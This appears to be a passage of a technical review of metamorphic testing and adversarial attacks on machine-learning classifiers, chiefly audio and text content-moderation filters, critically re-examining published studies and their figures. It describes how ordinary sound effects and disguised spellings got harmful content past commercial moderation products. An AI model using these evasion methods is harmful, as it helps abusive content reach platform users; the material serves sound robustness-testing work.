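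An audio filter might standardize loudness in the same way. If so, the louder copy of "see you at practice tomorrow" would have to get exactly the same score as the original, provided the boost did not distort the sound. The loudness relation would then be a necessary property instead of an expected one. If the filter flagged only the louder copy, the tester would know the code had a fault without asking anyone to listen.

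The other two ResNet relations involve retraining the network after swapping the color channels or rotating and flipping all the images. A network trained on the altered images could end up with different weights, so Dwarakanath and colleagues could not prove that the results would match. Instead, they showed that correct code gave similar results across several datasets and network designs. They measured how far the network's loss varied between versions of the images. For correct ResNet code this spread reached 4.8, and they counted a bug as caught if the spread exceeded 9. Any threshold from 5 to 9 would have caught the same number of bugs.

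The relations exposed all six bugs in the SVM and 8 of 16 in ResNet. Dwarakanath and colleagues report an overall share of 71%, but this counts the SVM bugs twice, once for each of two versions of the program. Counting each bug once gives 14 of 22, or 64%. The SVM result is also weak evidence of how well the relations find bugs, because all six bugs made the program read the labels from the wrong column of the data file. The ResNet relations missed all four bugs that altered the network's architecture, including one that made the network larger than intended. A larger network can treat swapped colors as consistently as the intended one, so the outputs don't reveal the mistake.

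Retraining also made the tests slow. Even with a tenth of the dataset, each training run took about 10 hours, and the whole study used 163 days of computing. The two exact relations need no retraining, and together they caught two of the eight bugs.

Gradient attacks are poorly suited to finding such faults. They can find adversarial examples in a network whose code is correct, so finding some in a buggy network isn't evidence of a bug. An attack follows the gradient of whatever function the program has learned. If the program learned from the wrong column of labels, the attack will still find changes that raise the loss, and its result won't show that the labels were wrong. For nearest neighbors, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the same k neighbors with the same votes.

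Dwarakanath and colleagues make a similar distinction. They classify research on adversarial examples as validation, which checks for poor training data or an unsuitable learning method, and their own work as verification, which checks for code that doesn't do what its programmers intended. A filter could pass all their tests and still flag a friendly clip when someone turns up the bass.

### One set of rotations, four ways to search

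Metamorphic testers and attackers can also start from the same set of changes and differ only in how they choose among them. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared several ways of choosing. It tested ordinary classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet), allowing rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of about a tenth of the image's width and height.

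A random search tries one random rotation and shift. "Worst of 10" tries ten at random and keeps the one on which the model does worst. A grid search tries all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The gradient search starts at a random setting and takes 200 steps, adjusting the angle and both shifts to increase the loss. The table gives the share of images that each model still classified correctly.

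| How the change was chosen | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One at random | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 at random | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On both sets of photographs, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy about as much as a single random change, and ten random tries reduced it far more. The random and grid searches also need only black-box access.

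The gradient does poorly because it gives only the uphill direction at the current setting. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks. A search that climbs the nearest one stops there, even if a much higher peak lies a few degrees away. The plots for the digits had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction. Earlier attacks on individual pixels, by contrast, had reached similarly high losses from different starting points, as in the PGD experiment by Mądry and colleagues. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the low peaks are a serious obstacle here because there are only three settings to adjust.

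The angles at which a model misclassified an image often formed separate ranges, so an image might fail at 10 degrees, pass at 15 and fail again at 20. This limits the use of repeated halving to find a critical setting. Halving worked for the bass boost in the earlier 100-feature example because the score rose steadily with the boost. On a real filter, a tester who found that a clip passed at a high boost could not assume it passed at every lower one.

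Audio effects such as a bass boost or an echo also have only a few settings. If a filter's loss is similarly uneven across those settings, a tester may do better with random tries or a grid than with gradients when looking for the setting at which the filter flags a harmless clip. This is a guess, because Engstrom and colleagues tested only images.

Their results also show that training on a known change protects a model only partly. After training on random rotations and shifts, the ImageNet model classified 68.6% of randomly changed images correctly, up from 63.4%, but its accuracy under grid search rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Training on the worst of ten random changes raised grid-search accuracy to 52.8%. Training the digit model to resist small pixel changes did not protect it against rotations. It classified 1.2% of images correctly under grid search, compared with 26.0% for the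 ordinary model.

A later study, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), confirmed that grid search finds the most adversarial rotations and shifts. In some experiments, a finer grid of 7,500 changes lowered accuracy only slightly further. A moderately fine grid therefore seems to come close to the true worst case for changes with so few settings.

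### From random errors to worst-case errors

A model's error rate under random noise can also indicate how close its nearest adversarial example is. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains the connection with a geometric argument.

An image of n numbers can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space, which moves when random noise with standard deviation σ is added to each number. If the border between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a weighted sum, only the part of this movement directly toward the border brings the image closer to an error.

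In that one direction, the noise has a standard deviation of just σ. If 1% of the noisy copies cross the border, it must be 2.33σ away, because a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. The general formula is

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where d is the distance to the nearest error, μ is the error rate in noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

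The noisy copies are much further from the original than the nearest error is, because the noise moves them in all n directions at once. Their typical distance from the original is σ√n, which is about 5.54 for σ = 0.1 and the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. For a model that fails on 1% of noisy copies, the nearest error is only 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer than the typical noisy copy.

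The gap between the typical noisy copy and the nearest error widens as inputs get longer. For a fifteen-second clip of 240,000 samples, the same noise would move a typical copy by about 49, over 200 times the distance to the nearest error, which would still be 0.23 away. So if a filter behaved like a weighted sum and flagged one in a hundred noisy copies of a harmless clip, an attacker could get the clip flagged by changing it far less than the noise does.

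Neural networks don't have flat borders, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model made 1% errors, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models were close to the formula's prediction. They concluded that adversarial examples are no closer than expected from the error rates in noise, and that explaining them doesn't require strangely shaped borders.

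The fit is rougher for single images. An ImageNet model labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photo "miniature poodle". The formula gave a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and an attack found one at 0.189. But when Ford and colleagues allowed any wrong label, the attack found an error at 0.024, about ten times closer than the formula's figure for the poodle.

They also use a theorem that does not depend on the shape of the border. If a model misclassifies a share μ of noisy copies, where μ is less than half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No other shape keeps errors farther away than a flat border does. The theorem covers only images that already contain noise, so for clean images the link depends on the experiments.

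The laboratory experiments also produced exceptions. A digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes did resist them, but it handled noise no better than an ordinary model. Resistance to noise also does not extend to every kind of distortion. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, a model trained on adversarial examples was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. Hardening a filter against attacks might therefore make it worse at handling some everyday distortions.

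Ordinary JPEG compression also made an ImageNet model much less accurate. The model, which had been trained on noisy images, classified 57% of very noisy images correctly, but only 10% after they were compressed, although people could hardly see the difference. Nobody had chosen the compression to fool the model. Ford and colleagues recommended that researchers who propose defenses against attacks also report results on a wide range of ordinary distortions.

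### Relations as a check during use

A running system can also use a metamorphic relation to help detect adversarial inputs. If an attacker has adjusted an image's pixels just enough to push it across a decision boundary, rotating the image slightly disturbs the adjustment, and the label may switch back. An ordinary image should usually keep its label after a slight rotation, so the system can treat a switch as a sign of tampering.

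Ordinary images can also change label when they are rotated or shifted. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, a single random rotation and shift reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 92.6% to 60.9%. At least 31.7% of the images therefore changed label with no attacker involved, and a detector using those transformations would have flagged all of them. Smaller rotations would cause fewer false alarms. An attacker who knows about the check can also search for a change that passes it.

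Engstrom and colleagues used metamorphic relations as a defense, applying several small random rotations and shifts to each input and taking the most common label. With the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, this voting lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs from 92.6% to 80.4% and raised accuracy under grid search only from 2.8% to 7.9%. Voting helps when most of the individual answers are already right, so it worked much better with a model trained on the worst of ten random changes from a slightly wider range. With that model, voting raised accuracy from 91.0% to 93.4% on unchanged photographs and from 71.2% to 81.5% under grid search.

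Before sending a warning, a moderation system could rerun a flagged clip at two other volumes and take the majority vote. Based on the earlier estimates for the Roblox classifier, about 307 clips in 10,000 would need the extra runs, which would increase computation by about 6%. This could remove false positives that depend on one particular volume, but not those that occur at every volume.

*Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* applies metamorphic relations to language models while they are in use, solving short problems. For each problem, the researchers also run the model on two edited versions, one made with a must-hold edit and the other with a must-change edit, as described earlier. The two results together indicate whether to trust the original answer, even when the correct answer is unknown.

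### Scoring many changes in 2026

The text stage of a cascade is a text classifier, so experiments on written language also matter for speech moderation. In *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, Karanam and Bhargav (2026) tested DistilBERT, a small language model that labels film reviews positive or negative. They used about 200 sentences, and the label stayed the same for 100% after they replaced words with synonyms, 98.5% after they added typing errors and 96.5% after they changed the word order. When they inserted "not" to reverse the meaning, the label changed in only 28.5% of cases.

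With 200 sentences, the results for typing errors and word order correspond to about three and seven failures, too few to say which change is harder for the model. Karanam and Bhargav's printed examples also suggest that some failures are spurious. Their word-order rule turned "the script kicks in" into "script the kicks in", which is no longer grammatical. In both printed examples of negation failures, the label changed from negative to positive, but the relation requires the label to change. One of these examples changed "it's a bad thing when" to "it's a not bad thing when", so the model arguably responded correctly.

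In both printed examples of typing errors, the model's label changed from positive to negative, but most readers would probably call the seed sentences negative. One describes efforts to breathe life into a "disjointed, haphazard script". If those readers are right, the model misclassified the seeds and labelled the misspelled versions correctly. The low figure for negation might still reflect a real weakness, but someone would have to read the edited sentences to know how much.

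Arif and colleagues work on a larger scale, with models for digits, photographs, traffic signs, driving scenes and pairs of written questions. They run every test that involves one or two changes and train a second model to predict the results of the rest. With three kinds of change, they run 91 combinations and predict the other 125. To save more time, they feed in the test inputs in batches of 100 and stop once the running results settle.

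They also tested whether starting with the simple combinations was a good choice. A second model made better predictions when trained on these than when trained on the same number of combinations picked at random. With the simple combinations, over 90% of its errors across all 216 combinations were within ten percentage points. It did least well where all three changes were fairly strong, and its training data included no results from those conditions. Even there, its estimate of average accuracy was never off by more than 11 points.

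The tool from Arif and colleagues adds to earlier work mainly by mapping where a classifier fails. Engstrom and colleagues reported one worst-case figure for a whole range of rotations and shifts. A tester using the tool can estimate accuracy in any part of its range, such as strong blur with normal brightness. If a speech filter's engineers built such a map from benign clips alone, each entry would give the percentage of clips the filter still labels benign, and the remainder would be the false positive rate under those conditions. They could then see whether, for example, compression raises that rate only when combined with background noise.

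The average over a region of the map gives every combination equal weight. In real use, mild distortions may be far more common than severe ones, so an operator would have to weight the entries by how often each combination occurs. The method also needs changes that come in a few meaningful levels of severity, and Arif and colleagues say it does not apply to gradient attacks.

Combining changes also makes it harder to know whether an image's original label is still correct. Arif and colleagues tried using an automatic measure of image quality to exclude images that had been changed too much. But some images were easy to recognize while others with the same score were impossible to identify. They conclude that choosing a cutoff requires knowledge of the application, and may require someone to look at the images.

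## Tests of audio moderation products and a comparison with gradient attacks

Outsiders can test a commercial moderation filter by sending it audio clips and reading the labels it returns. Wang and colleagues tested five products this way with MTAM, their metamorphic testing framework, and presented the work at a software engineering conference in Seoul in November 2025. They also ran gradient attacks on open models and scored both methods on the same scale.

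### Where the changes came from

Wang and colleagues wanted to test changes that people make in practice to get harmful audio past a filter. They collected 2,000 altered clips from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok and asked 20 annotators fluent in English and Chinese to listen to them. The annotators decided whether each clip was toxic (the study's word for harmful), whether someone had altered it on purpose to evade moderation, and how. The 1,603 clips that passed this check, 54.1% of them in English, came in similar numbers from the four platforms and included gaming, pranks, live streams and voice messages.

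Wang and colleagues derived their 14 relations from the toxic clips. Five relations each change one basic property of the sound: timing, stereo position, pitch, loudness, or what else is audible, such as noise. Seven combine basic changes into effects such as echo, reverb and bass boost. The other two change the speech itself, one with similar-sounding words or a different accent and the other with pauses and repetitions.

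Many of these changes also happen when nobody is trying to evade moderation, but the pilot can't show how common they are in ordinary recordings, because Wang and colleagues searched for clips that people had altered deliberately. They also don't report how often each of the 14 changes occurred among those clips.

They made the clips they sent to the products by taking harmful sentences from collections of online comments, sexual chats, novels and spam messages, and converting them to speech with text-to-speech software. This let them control the exact words in each clip, but such clips lack the laughter, crosstalk and room noise of real recordings. That may not much affect a cascade that judges only the transcript, but a filter that also uses tone of voice might behave quite differently on real speech.

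### Did the altered clips still sound harmful?

The relations produced 22,071 altered clips. Three annotators rated a random sample of 2,000 from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They heard one clip at a time in shuffled order, so they could not compare an altered clip with its original. Their average agreement was 4.91 that the clip was toxic, 4.29 that it was recognizable, and 4.07 that real users would alter a clip in this way.

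The annotators' agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, was 0.83, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If Wang and colleagues calculated it over all five points of the scale, two annotators gave the same score about 86% of the time.

The average toxicity score of 4.91 limits how many of the product failures can be spurious. Even if all the other clips scored the maximum of 5, at most 3% of the sampled clips, or 60 out of 2,000, can have scored 2 or lower. The products failed on much larger shares of the altered clips, so clips that were no longer harmful can explain only a small part of the failures.

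The doubtful clips could still explain much of the result for a single relation. If each relation supplied a fourteenth of the sample, or about 143 clips, and all 60 doubtful clips came from one relation, over 40% of that relation's clips would be doubtful. Separate ratings for each relation would settle this, but Wang and colleagues report only overall averages. The recognizability score is also less reassuring than the toxicity score, because its average of 4.29 is possible even if up to 24% of clips scored 2 or lower.

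All these ratings concern harmful sentences. The annotators confirmed that an insult with added reverb is still an insult, but they did not judge whether "see you at practice tomorrow" still sounds friendly with the same effect. A heavy effect could make a harmless remark sound menacing even if it leaves insults insulting, so a test on benign clips would need separate listener ratings.

### Results for five products

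Wang and colleagues tested two products that moderate English speech, Gladia and AssemblyAI, and three that moderate Chinese, Baidu, Nextdata and Tencent. They tested the English products on abuse and pornography and the Chinese ones on insults, pornography and spam, except that Tencent had no category for insults. They ran each product on 100 unaltered clips per category. The clips it flagged became the seeds, which they altered and ran through the product again.

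The study's main measure is the error finding rate (EFR), the share of generated test clips that the product gets wrong. Gladia, for instance, flagged 79 of the 100 abusive clips, so a relation that makes one altered version of each flagged clip yields 79 tests. With one such relation, Gladia labeled 67 of the 79 altered clips benign, an EFR of 84.8%.

The table shows how many unaltered clips each product flagged and two versions of its average error finding rate. Wang and colleagues reported the first version. The second is a simple average of the rates they published for each relation and category, with equal weight for each category.

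| Product | Unaltered harmful clips flagged | Reported average EFR | Average recalculated from published rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladia | 139 of 200 | 38.6% | 34.8% |
| AssemblyAI | 187 of 200 | 18.3% | 16.0% |
| Baidu | 233 of 300 | 35.1% | 34.9% |
| Nextdata | 241 of 300 | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Tencent | 86 of 200 | 51.1% | 46.1% |

The results section describes the reported figures as averages, although the abstract puts "up to" before them, as if they were maximums. The recalculated averages are all lower than the reported figures, by 0.2 to 5 percentage points. Leaving out one relation, the change in stereo position, reproduces the reported figures for Baidu and Nextdata but not for the other three products. These differences are too small to change the main finding that ordinary sound effects got many harmful clips past every product.

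Some of the rates also come from fewer clips than the paper lists. The list of seeds shows that Tencent flagged 33 spam clips, but nearly all its spam rates are multiples of one thirteenth, such as 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.2%, which suggests 13 clips. Its pornography rates fit 33 clips instead of the 53 listed, and Nextdata's pornography and spam rates fit 30 each instead of 97 and 48. With 13 clips, each clip moves the rate by 7.7 points, so the Tencent average is the least precise of the five.

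An average also hides large differences between relations. Tencent's rates for single relations ranged from 0% to 100%. A result for one product does not carry over to another either. The same relation got every insult past one Chinese product but only 3.3% of insults past another. An operator who wants to know how a product handles an echo in a conference room, for example, would have to test that product with that echo.

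The published results cover 13 of the 14 relations. They omit the change in loudness, so the study does not show whether turning up the volume would make any of the products change its label.

### What the error finding rate leaves out

The main experiment can find only false negatives, because every seed is a harmful clip that the product has already flagged. A filter that labeled every clip harmful would have an error finding rate of 0%, the best possible score, even though it would wrongly flag every benign clip.

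The error finding rate also leaves out harmful clips that the product misses before they are altered. Suppose filter A flags 90 of 100 harmful clips and misses 18 of those 90 after a change. Its rate is 20%, and it still catches 72 clips. Filter B flags only the 40 most blatant clips and misses 4 of them after the same change. Its rate is 10%, so it looks more robust than A, but it catches only 36 clips.

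The products in the study differ in the same way. Nextdata has a slightly lower average error finding rate than AssemblyAI, but it flagged 80% of the unaltered clips it was tested on, compared with 94% for AssemblyAI. Much of that gap comes from spam, which Wang and colleagues didn't test on AssemblyAI. Tencent missed 57% of the unaltered harmful clips. If it also missed the altered versions of those clips, it would have caught only about 21% of all the altered clips.

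A sixth product shows how misleading the rate could become. *Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested the audio moderation service of NetEase Yidun, another Chinese company, on unaltered English speech. On the paper's own set of clips, about half of them safe, Yidun labeled 50.49% correctly, roughly what it would have scored by labeling everything benign. Many of those clips are harmful only in tone, which could explain some of the misses. But Yidun also caught just 0.20% of the toxic clips in an older collection whose labels depend only on the words.

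If Wang and colleagues had tested Yidun with that older collection, they would have had about one seed for every 500 toxic clips. If those few seeds had kept their labels after a change, Yidun's error finding rate would have been 0%. The same results imply that Yidun wrongly flagged only about 0.3% of the benign clips, because it flagged very few clips of any kind. Ba and colleagues were comparing Yidun with their own detector, and Yidun's categories may not match their labels, so their result does not show how well the service performs in general.

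To make error finding rates comparable, a tester would also need to report the share of unaltered harmful clips that the product flags, the share of unaltered benign clips that it flags, and the share of benign clips that it starts to flag after each change. Wang and colleagues report only the first for the five products.

### The earlier study of text filters

The audio study takes its design from an earlier study with the same lead author. In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested text moderation software from Google, Baidu and Huawei, again using only harmful messages that the software had already flagged. They based 11 relations on ways people disguise written words, such as altering spellings, and on hiding a harmful sentence among harmless ones.

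Unlike the audio pilot, theirs gives some idea of how common deliberate evasion is. They drew 2,000 messages at random from existing collections. Annotators judged 1,476 of them toxic and found that 121 of those, about 8%, were deliberately disguised. That share applies only to those collections, which came from Twitter, a British forum, a Chinese shopping site and a set of Chinese insults.

The headline error finding rates from this study are 83.9% for Google, 51% for Baidu and 82.5% for Huawei. These are much higher than the audio results, but each is the rate for roughly the most effective relation, whereas the audio figures are averages. Averaging the published rates for single changes gives about 42%, 27% and 43%. Baidu is the only company in both studies, and its average was about 8 points higher for audio than for text. Errors in transcribing altered speech could explain the gap, but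 so could the different test sentences and relations.

In both studies, Wang and colleagues suggest that commercial products did better than academic models because companies add rules against disguised inputs, and they cite a Baidu patent as an example. The patent rules they describe remove unusual characters from text and convert decorative letters into normal ones. This explanation is reasonable for the text results but less convincing for audio, because distorting a sound does not add unusual characters, such as asterisks, to its transcript.

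The text study also compares its relations with two adversarial attacks, which search for word replacements that change a model's label. The attacks succeeded on 65.0% and 47.8% of inputs. Wang and colleagues contrast this with error finding rates above 85% for most of their own relations, but those rates come from a model they downloaded, while they describe the attacked model as their own. If they mean the model they trained for another part of the study, the relations averaged about 56% on it, which is between the success rates of the two attacks. The attacks took about 605 and 73 times as long to run as the relations, because they query the model repeatedly.

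Results for commercial filters also go out of date as companies update their products. In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) rechecked four published attacks on Perspective, the Google filter from the text study. The original attacks disguised toxic comments, lowering their scores from around 0.8 or 0.9 to below 0.3. When Ye and colleagues submitted the same disguised comments in 2022, all four scored between 0.55 and 0.88, high enough to be flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

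Perspective still had trouble with other disguises. Ye and colleagues inserted alternative spellings that people had used on social media into toxic comments, and kept 1,339 sentences that human reviewers found convincing. With the threshold at 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of these sentences in their original form and 67.2% when disguised. They used no benign sentences, so their results don't measure false positives either.

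No one appears to have independently replicated the audio study. Its error finding rates apply to the product versions that Wang and colleagues tested, and the vendors may have changed their filters since.

### Gradient attacks on open models

Wang and colleagues could not run gradient attacks on the products because they did not have the products' weights, so they compared the two methods on open academic models, one for English and one for Chinese. They used two white-box attacks, FGSM and PGD, and two black-box attacks.

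The Boundary Attack starts from an input that the model already misclassifies, such as a clip buried in noise. It moves the input toward the original in small steps while keeping the wrong label, so the difference from the original shrinks. Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO) estimates the gradient from the model's scores.

The table gives the error finding rate for each method and the average number of times it queried the model per input.

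| Method | Access | English model | Chinese model | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | White-box | 79.1% | 85.6% | 4.0 |
| PGD | White-box | 90.5% | 88.5% | 10.0 |
| Boundary Attack | Black-box | 35.0% | 29.9% | 10.0 |
| ZOO | Black-box | 10.5% | 25.3% | 24.8 |
| MTAM | Black-box | 57.2% | 41.4% | 1.0 |

The two gradient attacks, PGD and FGSM, found the most errors on both models. PGD lowered the English model's confidence in the original label by 92.9% on average, compared with 60.0% for FGSM. MTAM came third in both languages, ahead of the two black-box attacks, and used the fewest queries. Wang and colleagues conclude that MTAM "can find more errors in less running time", but the claim about errors is true only in comparison with the black-box attacks.

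Their overall figure for MTAM on academic models is 45.7% in the paper's abstract but 49.3% in its results section. The latter is the average of the English and Chinese rates in the table. Averaging the separate rates they published for an academic model on insults and pornography gives about 42%.

### How fair the comparison is

Wang and colleagues stopped both black-box attacks after ten iterations, to match PGD, which gave them very little chance to work. One PGD iteration uses the whole gradient, which a black-box attack needs many queries to estimate, so such attacks normally run for thousands of iterations. ZOO's basic method uses two queries to estimate one slope, so 24.8 queries would cover about 12 of the 240,000 samples in a fifteen-second clip. Ten steps also give the Boundary Attack little time to shrink its change to the clip. The low rates for both therefore show how the attacks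 perform when stopped early, and an attacker who ran them for longer could do considerably better.

The Boundary Attack also sometimes raised the model's confidence in a clip's original label. The change in confidence ranged from a fall of 86.9% to a rise of 40.9%. A rise does no harm when the clip is abusive, but a similar change that raised the harmful score of a benign clip could produce a false positive.

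The comparison is also unfair to MTAM, because its rate is an average over all the relations, including those that hardly ever work. An attacker could try several effects on each clip and keep whichever worked. In the main experiment, the most effective relation got 96.8% of insulting clips and 100% of pornographic ones past an academic model. If this was the English model in the comparison, that one relation beat PGD without using any gradients. Trying every relation on each clip could only raise the rate, and would take about a dozen queries per clip.

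The query counts also favor MTAM. Its count of 1.0 includes the run on the altered clip but not the run on the seed, though a tester can reuse the seed's label for every relation. It also leaves out any queries that Wang and colleagues made to the models while tuning their effects by grid search. For FGSM, they report 4.0 queries, although the standard version needs only one gradient calculation.

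Readers also cannot tell from the paper how loud the gradient attacks were. Wang and colleagues set the perturbation budget ε at no more than 0.1 and describe the changes as small enough not to affect human recognition, but whether that is true depends on the scale of ε, which they do not state.

Audio software often stores a waveform as numbers between −1 and 1. On that scale, an FGSM attack with ε = 0.1 moves every sample up or down by 0.1, which adds noise with an average (root-mean-square) level of 0.1. Speech that peaks at 1 typically has an average level of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so the noise level would be about 50–100% of the speech level and would drown out the quieter syllables. Any listener would notice the noise, and some might not understand the words.

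Some speech models rescale each clip so that its average level is 1. If the budget of 0.1 applied after that step, the noise would be a tenth as strong as the speech, or 20 decibels below it. Listeners would probably hear a hiss but follow the words easily. If the samples were instead whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, a common format for audio files, a shift of 0.1 would be less than one step and would disappear when the file was saved.

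Wang and colleagues report human ratings only for clips made with their own relations, so the ratings don't show whether the clips attacked with FGSM and PGD were still intelligible. Some of the errors those attacks found may be spurious, because a clip that nobody can understand is no longer clearly harmful. A fairer comparison would have the same listeners rate clips from every method and count only errors on clips they still judged harmful.

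Even a fair comparison on open models would not show how well gradient attacks work against the five products, because an attacker would have to prepare the clips on a substitute model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) describes a test of this approach on Qwen2, a model that answers questions about sound. The researchers used FGSM and PGD to alter clips to mislead the speech recognizer wav2vec2, then gave those clips to Qwen2. Qwen2 took longer to respond, but its answers kept largely the same meaning, with similarity scores above 0.8. This suggests that gradient attacks on audio can become much less effective when the attacker has no access to the target model. However, the test measured the meaning of whole answers, and a much smaller disturbance could change the label of a clip close to a moderation filter's threshold.

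## Human checks on whether a changed input keeps its label

When a metamorphic test or an attack reports an error, a person can check it by looking at the changed input and deciding its correct label. Researchers have done this mostly for text and images, and they often found that the change had altered the correct label, so the model's prediction was right.

### Checking 967 failures by hand

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched 1,024 papers and found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for written language. They collected 191 relations for 24 tasks, including 11 for content moderation and 10 for toxicity detection. They then used 36 of the relations in about 561,000 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2.

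The four tasks tested were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two people or things. None of them was content moderation. Ordinary code made the simple edits, such as swapping characters or adding an irrelevant sentence, and the language model Hermes 2 made the harder ones, such as paraphrases.

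On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation, with rates for single relations ranging from 0% to 80%. To find out how many violations were real errors, the three researchers divided 967 of them among themselves and read the inputs and outputs. They judged 62% to be real. (The paper's introduction instead gives 937 violations and about 60%.) In one real error, GPT-4 correctly answered that a text didn't settle whether a man was performing, but after a paraphrase it answered that he was.

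The edit itself was the most common cause of spurious failures. A rule meant to add a spelling mistake turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which many readers could not understand. Other edits changed too little, so the answer rightly stayed the same even though the relation required it to change.

Most of the remaining spurious failures came from comparing the outputs. The program measured how similar two answers were in meaning, and it sometimes failed to match answers that both amounted to "unknown", which caused 31% of the spurious failures in question answering. In relation naming, 24% arose because the model gave two different but correct answers, such as "son" and "successor" for how Charles II was related to Charles I. A moderation filter avoids this problem because its labels either match or don't. Cho and colleagues found no comparison failures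 when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which has three fixed answers.

The 62% is an average over relations, because the researchers sampled about three violations for each combination of model, task and relation. A relation with thousands of violations therefore counted no more than one with a few dozen. The rates for single relations are imprecise, since each comes from at most 36 violations. With 36 violations, a measured rate of 62% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

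Rerunning a test does not show whether its failure is spurious. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so Cho and colleagues reran every failing test nine times. Of the failures they had judged real, 21% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the spurious failures caused by bad edits. A bad edit is present in every run, so a tester who kept only the most consistent failures would keep a larger share of these spurious failures than of the real ones.

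Cho and colleagues also collected spurious failure rates from 15 earlier studies of language software. The rates ranged from 0% to 57%, with the highest in translation.

The share of failures that are spurious also depends on how good the classifier is. Suppose a heavy echo makes 50 of 1,000 harmless remarks sound truly threatening. A filter that classifies every clip correctly flags those 50, and the test reports 50 failures, all spurious. If a worse filter also wrongly flags 100 of the other clips, a third of its 150 reported failures are spurious. If its engineers then reduce those 100 errors to 10, the spurious share rises to 83%, even though the filter has improved and the test is the same.

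### Generated sentences and images

An older study found a similar rate for language tests. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, applied four methods of changing sentences to five language models and got 3,262 reported errors from 8,000 tests. They had three paid workers label each sentence in a sample of 500 of these errors. In 44% of cases, the label most workers chose differed from the assumed label. In one example, "frustrating patchwork" had become "sparkling patchwork", but the assumed label for the review was still negative.

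The number of real errors in the 8,000 tests would be about 1,827, not 1,435 as the paper states. The paper's figure is 44% of 3,262, so it is the estimated number of spurious failures.

The workers also judged that 71% of the changed sentences no longer meant the same as the originals. Since only 44% had a new label, at least 27% had changed in meaning but kept their label. Huang and colleagues give the example of changing "at home" to "at cinema" in "I watched the movie at home, it was nice". The review is still positive, but the answer to "Where did they watch it?" is different.

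The 44% figure applies partly to adversarial examples, because Huang and colleagues count attacks on language models as a kind of testing, and one of their four methods is BAE ("BERT-base Adversarial Examples"). An attack may be more prone to spurious failures than a preset change, because it searches for any change that flips the model's answer. If the model is good, the easiest change to find may be one that also changes the correct answer.

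Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied the same problem in images. They used five programs to generate images that a classifier got wrong, then asked 220 people what the images showed. They called an image valid if people could give it a label from the classifier's list, even if that label differed from the seed image's. The table shows their results for images that started as a handwritten 5 or as a 5 on a house number.

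| Program | How it changes the image | Handwritten digits: valid / valid images that kept the label | House numbers: valid / valid images that kept the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Changes brightness or covers patches | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% |
| DLFuzz | Adds faint noise | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% |
| Sinvad | Alters the input to an image-generating model | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Alters the early layers of an image-generating model | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% |
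| DeepJanus | Redraws the digit's outline | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% |

A realistic input can still make a bad test if its label has changed. People recognized 90% of Sinvad's house numbers as digits, but only 9% of those still showed the original 5. Sinvad had turned the rest into other digits, so the classifier's supposed errors may have been correct answers. Across the five programs, an average of only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label.

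Two people judged whether each image was valid, and these figures leave out the images on which they disagreed, about a quarter to a third of those showing house numbers. People cannot always agree on the correct label either. This matters for moderation, where listeners may disagree about whether a remark is a threat.

Spurious failures can also come from errors in the test data. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*, tested whether image classifiers respond to the object or to its background. When they corrupted the background, they expected the label to stay the same, and 96.4% of the violations they checked were real. When they corrupted the object, they expected a new label or lower confidence, and only 64.1% were real. The spurious failures came mainly from poor annotations of where the object was. A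 test that cuts an insult out of a recording would have the same problem if its timestamps were wrong, because part of the insult might remain.

### Attacks that listeners were not supposed to hear

Researchers usually argue that an audio attack preserves the label because nobody can hear the change. They often support this by measuring how quiet the added sound is. *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020) compared such a measurement with what people hear.

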